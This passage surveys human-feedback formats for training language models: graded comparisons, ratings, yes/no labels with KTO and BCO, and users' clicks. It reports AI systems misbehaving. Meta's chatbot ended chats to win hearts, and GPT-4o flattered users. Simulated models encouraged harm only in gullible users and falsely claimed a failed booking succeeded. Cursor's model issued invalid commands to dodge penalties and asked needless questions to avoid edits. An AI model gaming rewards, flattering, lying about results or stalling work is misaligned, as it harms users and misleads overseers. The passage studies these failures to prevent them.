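In a graded comparison, the rater also says how much better the preferred answer is. Llama 3's raters chose from four grades: significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. Meta trained only on pairs with the top two grades and treated those two alike. For Llama 2, it had used the grades to set a margin, a target for the gap between the two answers' rewards. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

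Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, object that this throws away information that raters have already spent time producing. They treat each grade as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first answer. "Better" counts as 1, a tie as 0.5, "slightly better" as 0.75 and "slightly worse" as 0.25. If Z is this number and d is the difference between the first answer's reward and the second's, the penalty for the pair is:

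−Z × log(1 / (1 + exp(−d))) − (1 − Z) × log(1 / (1 + exp(d)))

When Z is 1 or 0, this is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. When Z is 0.75, the penalty is smallest at a reward gap of 1.1.

Grades can make labels less noisy than forced choices. Suppose three in four people prefer A to B, and a choice of A is labelled 1 and a choice of B is labelled 0. If raters must choose, the labels average 0.75, but each is wrong by 0.25 or 0.75. If raters can also call a tie, labelled 0.5, and half do so while the other half choose A, the average is still 0.75, but every label is wrong by only 0.25 and the variance falls by two thirds.

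Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result using Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a model can fit pure noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee of accuracy on new examples. Graded labels never have higher complexity than two-way choices, provided the average grade equals the true share of people who prefer the first answer.

Real grades may not meet that condition. Suppose two answers are identical except for a typo. Perhaps 95% of people would choose the clean version, but nearly all of them would call it only slightly better. The label would be 0.75 instead of 0.95, giving a reward gap of 1.1 instead of 2.9. A developer may prefer the smaller gap because a typo is a small fault, but the label no longer measures the share of people who prefer the answer. Adding more raters wouldn't correct the difference. Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that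 "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, but raters would then have to predict other people's choices as well as make their own.

The paper's experiments measured the benefit of grades when the condition holds exactly. The researchers treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth, generated labels from them and trained two small reward models. Using five grades instead of two-way choices raised accuracy on RewardBench, a public test unlike the training data, from 77% to 81% for one model and from 82% to 86% for the other. On data similar to the training set, the gains were under half a percentage point. In a separate experiment, replacing some decisive pairs with ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy, but training only on ties left both models at or below chance.

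Human grades have produced smaller gains. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected graded comparisons for an NVIDIA dataset that preceded HelpSteer3 and trained reward models on them in three ways. The first did not use the grades. The second used them to set a margin, as Llama 2 had. The third multiplied each pair's penalty by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair graded "much better" counted three times as much as one graded "slightly better". On RewardBench, the first two each scored 91.5% and the third scored 92.7%. The test has 2,985 items, so each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

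Weighting makes the clearest pairs count more in training. Meta went further and gave pairs with the two weakest grades no weight. It described these pairs as having similar responses, and a reward model learns little from near-copies. Discarding them may therefore be consistent with the earlier result that close comparisons reveal most about the size of a reward gap.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit remains after further training. When Wang and colleagues used the same three methods to train language models directly with DPO, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, each with a margin of error of about three points.

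### Raters who use the scale differently

Raters disagree about what a score of 3 means, and one rater's standard can drift over a long session. The painting experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, while another did so in 81%. Scores varied this much even though each expert had written descriptions of the five levels and could look at reference paintings throughout. Some of the spread arose because experts in different categories judged different paintings.

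Differences in how raters use a scale can reverse the order of two answers. If a strict rater gives a good answer 3 and a lenient rater gives a weaker one 4, the weaker answer ends up with the higher score. Having the same rater score both answers and using only the difference removes the effect of a general tendency to be strict or lenient. It doesn't correct for how widely each rater spreads the scores, so the same pair may produce a gap of one point from one rater and four from another.

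A plain comparison avoids both problems because it records only which answer the rater preferred. Graded comparisons partly reintroduce them, since raters can also disagree about what "slightly better" means. Allowing ties can do the same. Some of the painting experts never declared a tie, while one did so for about a quarter of pairs.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is especially useful because it has both scores and comparisons for the same answers. For each prompt, three to five raters read two answers and scored each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and rated how much better it was. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

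The two records mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Two answers can both deserve a 3 even when raters reliably prefer one. Wang and colleagues also report that early attempts to turn scores into comparisons gave poor training data for Bradley–Terry reward models, which fits the Mechanical Turk results.

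Reward models trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons. The best one trained on ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7%. The margin of error is about one point, so the first two scores are indistinguishable and the gain from combining the formats is uncertain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the training method uses everything the raters recorded, including how strongly they preferred an answer.

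Their design may make the formats look more alike than they are. Raters scored the answers just before comparing them, so many may have chosen the answer they had scored higher. Using a separate group for each format, as in the Mechanical Turk experiments, would be a stricter test. But the design suits a developer who wants both records, since raters read the answers only once.

Ratings are also useful when a developer needs to know whether an answer is good enough. The rewards from Wang and colleagues' best comparison-based model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and a developer can interpret a reward of −10 only by comparing it with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The model trained on ratings gave scores from about 0 to 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so a developer can use it to discard every training example that scores below 3.

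Zhao and colleagues used a few ratings to convert the ranking from their comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. They anchored the scale with paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. With these anchors, two conversion methods gave scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without them. Collecting all the ratings took about 7 of the study's 115 hours.

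## Can yes/no judgements replace comparisons?

A rater reads one answer to give a yes/no judgement and two to make a comparison, so two yes/no judgements take about as much reading as one comparison. How much the learner gains from them depends on how strict raters are. Suppose a rater perceives each answer's quality with a separate bell-curve error, all raters apply the same known standard, and the two answers are equally good. If half of raters would pass each answer, one yes/no judgement on each carries as much Fisher information about the quality gap as one comparison. If 95% would pass each answer, the two judgements carry about a third as much as the comparison, and at 99% about a ninth.

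Bradley–Terry reward models and DPO can't use yes/no judgements directly, because both learn from pairs. Two methods from 2024 removed that obstacle.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train a language model directly on single answers marked good or bad. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

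KTO starts by calculating an implied reward for each judged answer, much as DPO does:

r = log(probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model)

For a 200-word answer, an r of 30 means the model now gives each word a probability about 16% higher than it did at the start.

KTO then needs a reference point, z. In theory, this is the average implied reward of all the answers the current model might give to the prompt. Generating new answers at every step would be slow, so KTO instead matches each prompt in the current step's small batch of examples with the answer to a different prompt, and averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it sets z to zero.

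The penalty for each example depends on the rater's verdict:

good answer: w_good × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

bad answer: w_bad × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, β sets how quickly the penalty levels off, and the two w's are weights. With β at 0.1, r at 30, z at 10 and both weights at 1, the penalty is 0.12 if the rater said yes and 0.88 if the rater said no. Training reduces the penalty, so it makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. If the model makes a good answer more likely through a crude change that also affects its other answers, z rises along with r and the penalty barely falls.

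An example has the most influence on the model when r equals z, and only 7% as much when β(r − z) reaches 4 or −4. Under KTO, an answer marked good therefore has almost no effect if the model has become far less likely to produce it than it was at the start. This helps if the label is wrong, but hurts if the label is right and the answer is hard to learn. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better when comparisons contain few errors and contradictions, and KTO to work better when they contain more.

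The method draws less on psychology than its name suggests. By default, it gives losses and gains equal weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues also think people almost certainly value text differently from the monetary gambles that Kahneman and Tversky studied.

### When one label is much more common

If a dataset contains ten bad answers for every good one, the bad ones will dominate training unless the developer adjusts the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

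(w_good × number of good answers) / (w_bad × number of bad answers)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, and w_bad at 1, each good answer should get a weight of 10 to 15. They found this range by experiment, and the best value varied. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on a mixture of three public datasets, and 1 to 1 on a fourth. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest that giving the bad answers more total weight may work better.

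In one experiment, researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training a Llama model with seven billion parameters. With the weights on good and bad answers adjusted, KTO still did at least as well as DPO trained on the full set of pairs. KTO may still have done worse than it would have with all the data.

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) used a version of KTO to train LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words across a whole text instead of writing from left to right. Discarding good answers hurt the results much more than discarding bad ones, even though they kept the total weight of the two labels equal. Weights can restore the balance between labels, but they can't replace the missing examples. They also magnify errors, because a bad answer wrongly marked good counts 13 times if its weight is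 13.

### How KTO compares with DPO

The best-known results come from a model based on Mistral 7B, which Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on the public UltraFeedback dataset. They tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) and questions in several languages (TyDi QA).

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
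| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| KTO, both answers to each prompt | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 |
| KTO with a logarithmic penalty | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, and by 10 points when it was trained on only one of the two answers to each prompt. All the GSM8K scores in this set of experiments are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the researchers used 200 questions. If so, chance is unlikely to explain the 13.5-point lead but could easily explain the 3.5-point gap between the two KTO versions. The lead also depended on the settings, since doubling the weight on good answers cut KTO's score to 43.0. UltraFeedback's judgements came from an AI model, so this experiment involved no human raters.

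A second experiment did use people's judgements, from a dataset called OpenAssistant. Paid workers compared each trained model's answers to 214 prompts with the dataset's reference answers. They preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time.

Later work has not found a consistent winner:

- Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic's public comparison data.
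- *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a near tie on programming. Both methods learned from the same pool of programs, which software tests had marked as passing or failing, and across seven scores they never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points.
- Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, modified both losses to imitate how people perceive probabilities. The modified versions, trained on stored data, matched methods that keep generating new answers during training. The improvement was available with either format.

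KTO keeps one practical advantage in such settings. If every program written for a prompt fails its tests, DPO has no pair to learn from, while KTO can still use each failure.

### Why an ordinary classifier works

Jung and colleagues explained why single labels can do the work of pairs. Let a be the implied reward of a good answer and b that of a bad answer to the same prompt, both multiplied by β. DPO's penalty for the pair is −log σ(a − b). An ordinary classifier that learns to tell good answers from bad ones has a penalty of −log σ(a) for the good answer and −log σ(−b) for the bad one. The classifier's total is always larger:

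−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

In the proof, (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b) expands to 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b, which is greater than 1 + e^(b−a). Taking logarithms gives the inequality. A developer who reduces the classifier's penalty to near zero therefore reduces DPO's penalty to at least as low a value, without comparing the two answers.

The bound can be loose. If a is 3.2 and b is 1, DPO's penalty is only 0.11 because the good answer's reward is well above the bad one's. The classifier's penalty is 1.35 because its boundary is zero and the bad answer's reward is above that. Subtracting the midpoint, 2.1, from both rewards leaves DPO's penalty unchanged and lowers the classifier's to 0.57. Jung and colleagues' method, Binary Classifier Optimisation (BCO), makes this correction throughout training by subtracting the midpoint between the average reward of good answers and that of bad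 ones.

The last row of the table shows the result for almost the same loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's penalty with the classifier's logarithmic one but kept their own reference point, and the GSM8K score fell to 42.5, close to DPO's 40.0. KTO's lead in that experiment therefore probably came from its penalty, which levels off on outlying examples, rather than from its use of single labels.

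The inequality assumes that the good and bad answers come from the same mix of prompts, which may not be true of real verdicts. If a model writes well but programs badly, most of its thumbs up will be on writing and most of its thumbs down on code, and a classifier can succeed by learning to tell writing from code. Comparisons avoid this problem because both answers are to the same prompt, so the prompt's effect cancels. BCO addresses it by reweighting the bad answers. If a prompt is four times as typical of the thumbs-up data as of the thumbs-down data, a bad answer to it gets a weight of 4. If the ratio is reversed, the weight is 1/4.

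To test this, Jung and colleagues turned UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores into simulated yes/no judgements, counting a 5 as thumbs up and anything lower as thumbs down. A small model trained with the plain classifier loss beat GPT-3.5's answers 12.2% of the time. Shifting the rewards raised this to 13.8%, reweighting the prompts raised it to 14.8%, and doing both raised it to 16.2%. KTO did not improve the same small model on two of three datasets of this kind.

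### Classifiers as reward models

The same idea works for a separate reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) marked the winner of each comparison as good and the loser as bad, then trained ordinary classifiers on the individual answers. Across more than 12,000 runs, they varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers held up better as errors increased.

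They argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so it doesn't matter if a classifier distorts the size of the gaps between their scores. That is true of their test, in which the reward model picked the best of 500 answers, but less true of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, where the ideal solution depends on the size of those gaps. They also simulated their raters with an existing reward model, adding more errors on closer pairs, so the results cover random error but not shared bias.

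### Labels that no rater gave

Most of this evidence is weakened by its use of yes/no judgements derived from comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues had no large set of real yes/no judgements, so they took comparisons and marked the preferred answer good and the other bad. They call this a naive assumption. If both answers were poor, the better one was still marked good.

Splitting comparisons also makes the labels cleaner than real yes/no judgements would be. Each pair yields one "good" label and one "bad" label, however hard the prompt or strict the rater. Keeping only one answer per prompt removes the pairs from the training data, but the rater still saw both answers when choosing between them. These experiments show that an algorithm can learn without pairs, but they don't test whether raters judge an answer as well when they see it alone.

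The labels in the other studies came from software tests, cut-off scores and simulated raters. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used labels that involved no judgement. To teach a model to write like a particular user, they labelled that user's past writing as good and other users' writing as bad.

Other people's writing isn't really bad, however. It contains plenty that the user would also want, such as correct grammar and the usual form of a product review, and a model that learns to avoid all of it gets worse. On all five writing tasks, plain KTO and BCO produced text that shared fewer words with what the user had actually written than a model trained only on the user's own texts did. Ma and colleagues corrected for the overlap. They estimated the share α of other users' writing that fits the target user's preferences, and changed the penalty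 for "bad" examples to

(1 / (1 − α)) × (penalty on others' writing as bad − α × penalty on the user's own writing as bad)

with a floor of zero. The corrected method had the highest word overlap on all five tasks, including against a method based on DPO. A missing thumbs up poses a similar problem, since an answer that nobody praised may still be good.

### Asking people directly

Few studies collect yes/no judgements from people and test them against comparisons. The closest, *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), had people mark 250,000 generated videos as pass or fail on three points: whether the motion was physically plausible, whether the subject was deformed and whether the video matched the prompt. Five raters also judged a subset of the videos in both formats. They agreed 77.3% of the time on pass/fail verdicts and 54.7% on comparisons.

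The raw agreement rates exaggerate the difference. Kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance, was 0.49 for pass/fail and 0.35 for comparisons. The agreement rates and kappas together imply that two raters would agree by chance about 55% of the time on pass/fail but only 30% of the time on comparisons. Chance agreement on a two-way choice can't fall below 50%, so the raters who compared videos must have had more than two options, probably including ties. The kappas still favour pass/fail, but they measure consistency, not accuracy. The result also may not extend to essays, because deciding whether an essay is good enough is harder than spotting a deformed hand.

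To train a reward model, Lian and colleagues paired videos that passed with videos that failed, often from different prompts. They also paired passing videos with each other as ties, so that the reward model would not give a few of them extreme rewards. They didn't do this with failed videos, because one can be much worse than another. On physical flaws and deformities, the model judged 78.5% of test cases correctly, against 67.4% for the best existing model. The existing models were trained on different data, so we can't credit the gain to the format alone. Pairing across prompts brings back the prompt effects that same-prompt comparisons cancel. Sun and colleagues found that such pairs improved their reward models, but their simulated rater used the same scale for every prompt, which people may not do.

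For text, the question is largely open. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters compared two long answers and marked passages they liked or disliked. The paper leaves to future research whether the raters needed the second answer to make them read carefully or could have worked from one answer alone. If a second answer makes raters notice omissions and errors, judging answers one at a time would save reading time but reduce accuracy.

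### The threshold problem

A yes/no judgement depends on what the rater considers good enough as well as on the answer. If t is a rater's standard, the counterpart of the Bradley–Terry formula is:

P(yes to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − t)))

As with ratings, the worse answer can come out ahead when raters differ in strictness. If answer A has a reward of 0.5 and answer B has 0, a strict rater (t = 1.1) passes A 35% of the time, while a lenient rater (t = −1.1) passes B 75% of the time.

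The harm from differences in raters' strictness depends on how answers are assigned. If the developer assigns answers to raters at random, these differences act as random error and average out as judgements accumulate. If lawyers judge all the legal answers and are stricter than everyone else, the model learns that legal answers are bad, however many judgements the developer collects. Neither KTO nor BCO corrects for this, because each uses one reference point for all raters. A developer can estimate a separate threshold t for each rater, but only if raters judge some of the same answers or receive them at random. Otherwise, the developer can't tell a strict rater from one who happened to see bad answers.

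Clear instructions can bring raters' standards closer together. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, three experts judged whether each answer was correct. After the researchers improved the instructions, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 61% to 75%. The experts also compared answers, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%, so vague instructions were probably hurting both formats. A quarter of the correctness verdicts were still not unanimous, even though correctness seems like a matter of fact.

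Showing raters examples beforehand can also help. Zhao and colleagues gave their painting experts a preview to help them form a sense of the scale before they scored single works. A yes/no judgement needs one dividing line instead of four, but raters still have to learn where it is.

### Questions with a natural yes or no

A rater's threshold for saying yes matters least when the question itself supplies the standard. Raters have to decide for themselves what counts as good when asked "Is this answer good?", but not when asked "Does this answer claim to come from a human?" In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues broke good behaviour for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow into separate rules and asked raters about one rule at a time. They also collected comparisons, because two answers can follow every rule and still differ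 in usefulness.

Judging rule by rule also shows what went wrong, which a general thumbs down does not. But it takes more questions. A developer with twenty rules needs up to twenty verdicts per answer, though the rater has to read the answer only once. *RLBFF* (2025) looked for existing yes/no judgements on individual principles and found none, so it extracted them from NVIDIA's written feedback, recording which principles each comment mentioned and whether the answer met them. The resulting data cover only the principles that raters thought to mention.

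A small pilot can show whether a question suits a yes/no answer. For *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on teaching models to ask good research questions, raters began by scoring questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding. A quarter of the way through, more than 85% of the scores were either 1 or 5, so yes/no judgements would have lost little information. If most scores in a pilot fall between 2 and 4, a yes/no question would force raters to split what they see as a continuous range, and many verdicts would depend on where each rater set the cutoff.

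## What goes wrong when users' clicks are the feedback?

Developers pay hired raters for the time they spend reading. Chatbot users read the answers anyway, so a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart from them costs the developer almost nothing. Methods such as KTO can learn from these ratings of single answers, without needing comparisons between answers. But the developer doesn't choose which answers users rate, gives users no instructions and can't check whether they noticed a mistake.

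### Few users click, and they are not typical

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, the presence or absence of a heart carries at most about 0.011 bits per message. Meta's training set had 100,000 examples with hearts. A product that sends a million messages a month would need about eight years to collect that many at the same 0.1% rate.

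People often give no feedback even when an answer doesn't help them. In *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 16 chatbot users described what they do when a conversation goes wrong. Many repeat or rephrase the request, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Others start a new conversation, switch to another chatbot or do the work themselves. Four of the five inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

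Users who click tend to have strong feelings about the answer. Anthropic expects the ratings of its Claude chatbot to over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. If satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates, the approval rate is wrong. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user, and 1% of satisfied users click but 5% of dissatisfied ones do. The developer receives 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, an approval rate of 44% instead of 80%. The developer could easily get the same counts if only 44% of users were satisfied and all users were equally likely to click, so it can't tell from the counts which is true.

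Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with an approval rate of 34% and an estimated true quality of 83%, though both figures come from their own earlier filing. Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and weights topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of clicks. They tested it by simulating clicks on answers that GPT-4 had scored. The raw approval rate was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the corrected rate by 4 to 13. But the correction needed a rough prior estimate of how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to click. Without it, the error was 22 to 33 points. They suggest getting this estimate from the click counts, but as the example shows, the counts fit more than one explanation. It would be safer to have paid raters judge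 a random sample of conversations.

Users also click more in some kinds of conversation than in others. Meta's hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and chats in which users bonded with the AI. Meta counted every message without a heart as a negative example when training its reward model, so the model learned to predict when people leave hearts, which depends only partly on how good the answer is.

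### A click records how an answer felt at the time

Users usually click before they know how the advice turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated Claude interactions for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory, for example, or write a message to an ex-partner that the user sends word for word. In all three categories, such exchanges had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

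Users gave a thumbs up less often than average when there were signs that they had acted on a distorted value judgement or in a way that didn't reflect their values. This drop is partly due to how these cases were identified, because the signs often included expressions of regret. Users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still gave a thumbs up more often than average. Asking for feedback a week later would therefore catch advice that users come to regret, but not errors they never discover.

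The study can't show that users prefer harmful answers, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts written to invite this kind of harm, they picked the answer it scored highest out of up to 32. This didn't make harmful answers much more or less common, so the reward model lacked the strong preference for them that the clicks would suggest.

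### Meta's live test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three learned from a reward model for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for safety, weighted 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight on a third reward model, which predicted hearts. That weight was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive one. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

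| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

From a baseline of about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version gained about 97 and the aggressive one 280. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version's gain and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one's. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can leave many hearts. The true uncertainty is probably larger, and the moderate version's gain could be close to zero.

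The aggressive version began ending conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again when the user typed more. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this correlation, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, even though saying goodbye had not made those chats pleasant.

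Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking (raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure) only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version seems to have a milder form of the same fault. Its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores together, so that a farewell would earn a reward only where it made sense.

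Meta's signal favoured ending a conversation, but a different signal can favour prolonging it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work on companion chatbots for Chai Research. In one version of the method, a response counted as good if the user replied to it, and a reward model trained on such labels chose among several candidate responses. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users kept returning. Like Meta's signal, Chai's did not record whether the conversation had done the user any good.

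### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving clicks was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the existing reward signals. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results from training with and without the thumbs signal, so we don't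 know how much of the shift came from clicks.

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on its standard test sets and gave it to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The user trial relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of data used in training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their clicks will also do well in that kind of trial.

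Two days after the release was complete, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It also announced several changes to its procedures:

- Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release, even if user trials look good and the evidence is only testers' impressions.
- Pre-release testing will include sycophancy.
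- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Even small updates will come with a public account of their known limitations.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not announce an end to training on clicks in either post.

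### Models that single out receptive users

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days, but a model that misbehaves only with certain users would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such models in simulation. They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model with KTO on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users played by another language model.

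In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Each user had a short background description, and the minority's descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so when the descriptions didn't call the minority gullible.

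If the model had to treat all users alike, encouraging harm would lose approval from 98% of them and gain it from 2%. Once it can distinguish the two groups, it can encourage harm only among the 2%, gaining their approval without losing anyone else's. This is usually harder with paid raters, because the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer, whereas a user's conversation can reveal a lot about that user.

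In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. Mixing in standard safety data also did little to help in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

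The simulation shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often that happens in deployed products. The researchers designed the settings to reward bad behaviour, and real users may not reveal their susceptibility so clearly. They concede that another of their settings, in which users have good experiences after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. The same problems did appear in a different family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

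### Signals read from behaviour

Because so few users click, developers also look for signs of dissatisfaction in what users do next, such as rephrasing a question, correcting the answer or deleting the code they were given.

Such signs are hard to read in ordinary conversation. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from users' wording and checked the results against users' own reports. They measured how well a detector finds dissatisfied users without raising false alarms. On this measure, random guessing would score 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied labels, and a perfect detector would score 100%. The best English results were about 15 points above chance. Comparing a message with the user's previous one may make dissatisfaction easier to detect.

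Follow-up messages can be useful to a model even when they are hard to classify. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's complaint or rephrased question. Including this feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. However, an AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). More than half the feedback also didn't apply to other users. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad.

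Fixing one answer is easier than training a model to do better next time. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of such feedback in training helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had somewhat more success with a method that needs no labels. For each word of an answer, the model calculates

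log(probability of the word given the user's follow-up / probability without it)

and training makes words with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. With the complaint in view, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. After training on 14,000 real conversations, four small models improved by 0.9 to 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Most other changes were small, and one model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts.

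Programming offers a clearer signal, because users keep code that works and remove code that doesn't. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trained its coding model on users' responses, producing a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

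The model also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The model then learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

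Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done won't put up with them. This is plausible for broken commands, which annoy users immediately, but much less plausible for flattery, which can please users for as long as it continues.

### Using clicks to measure and to find failures

Clicks can still be useful to developers who don't train on them. Han and colleagues took ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, and scored them on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts using the reward model that predicted hearts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Clicks also correlated with continued use, a longer-term sign of satisfaction. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the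 second week, and the same difference in thumbs down went with 7% lower odds. But people may return to a chatbot because they depend on it, so continued use doesn't show that it helped them.

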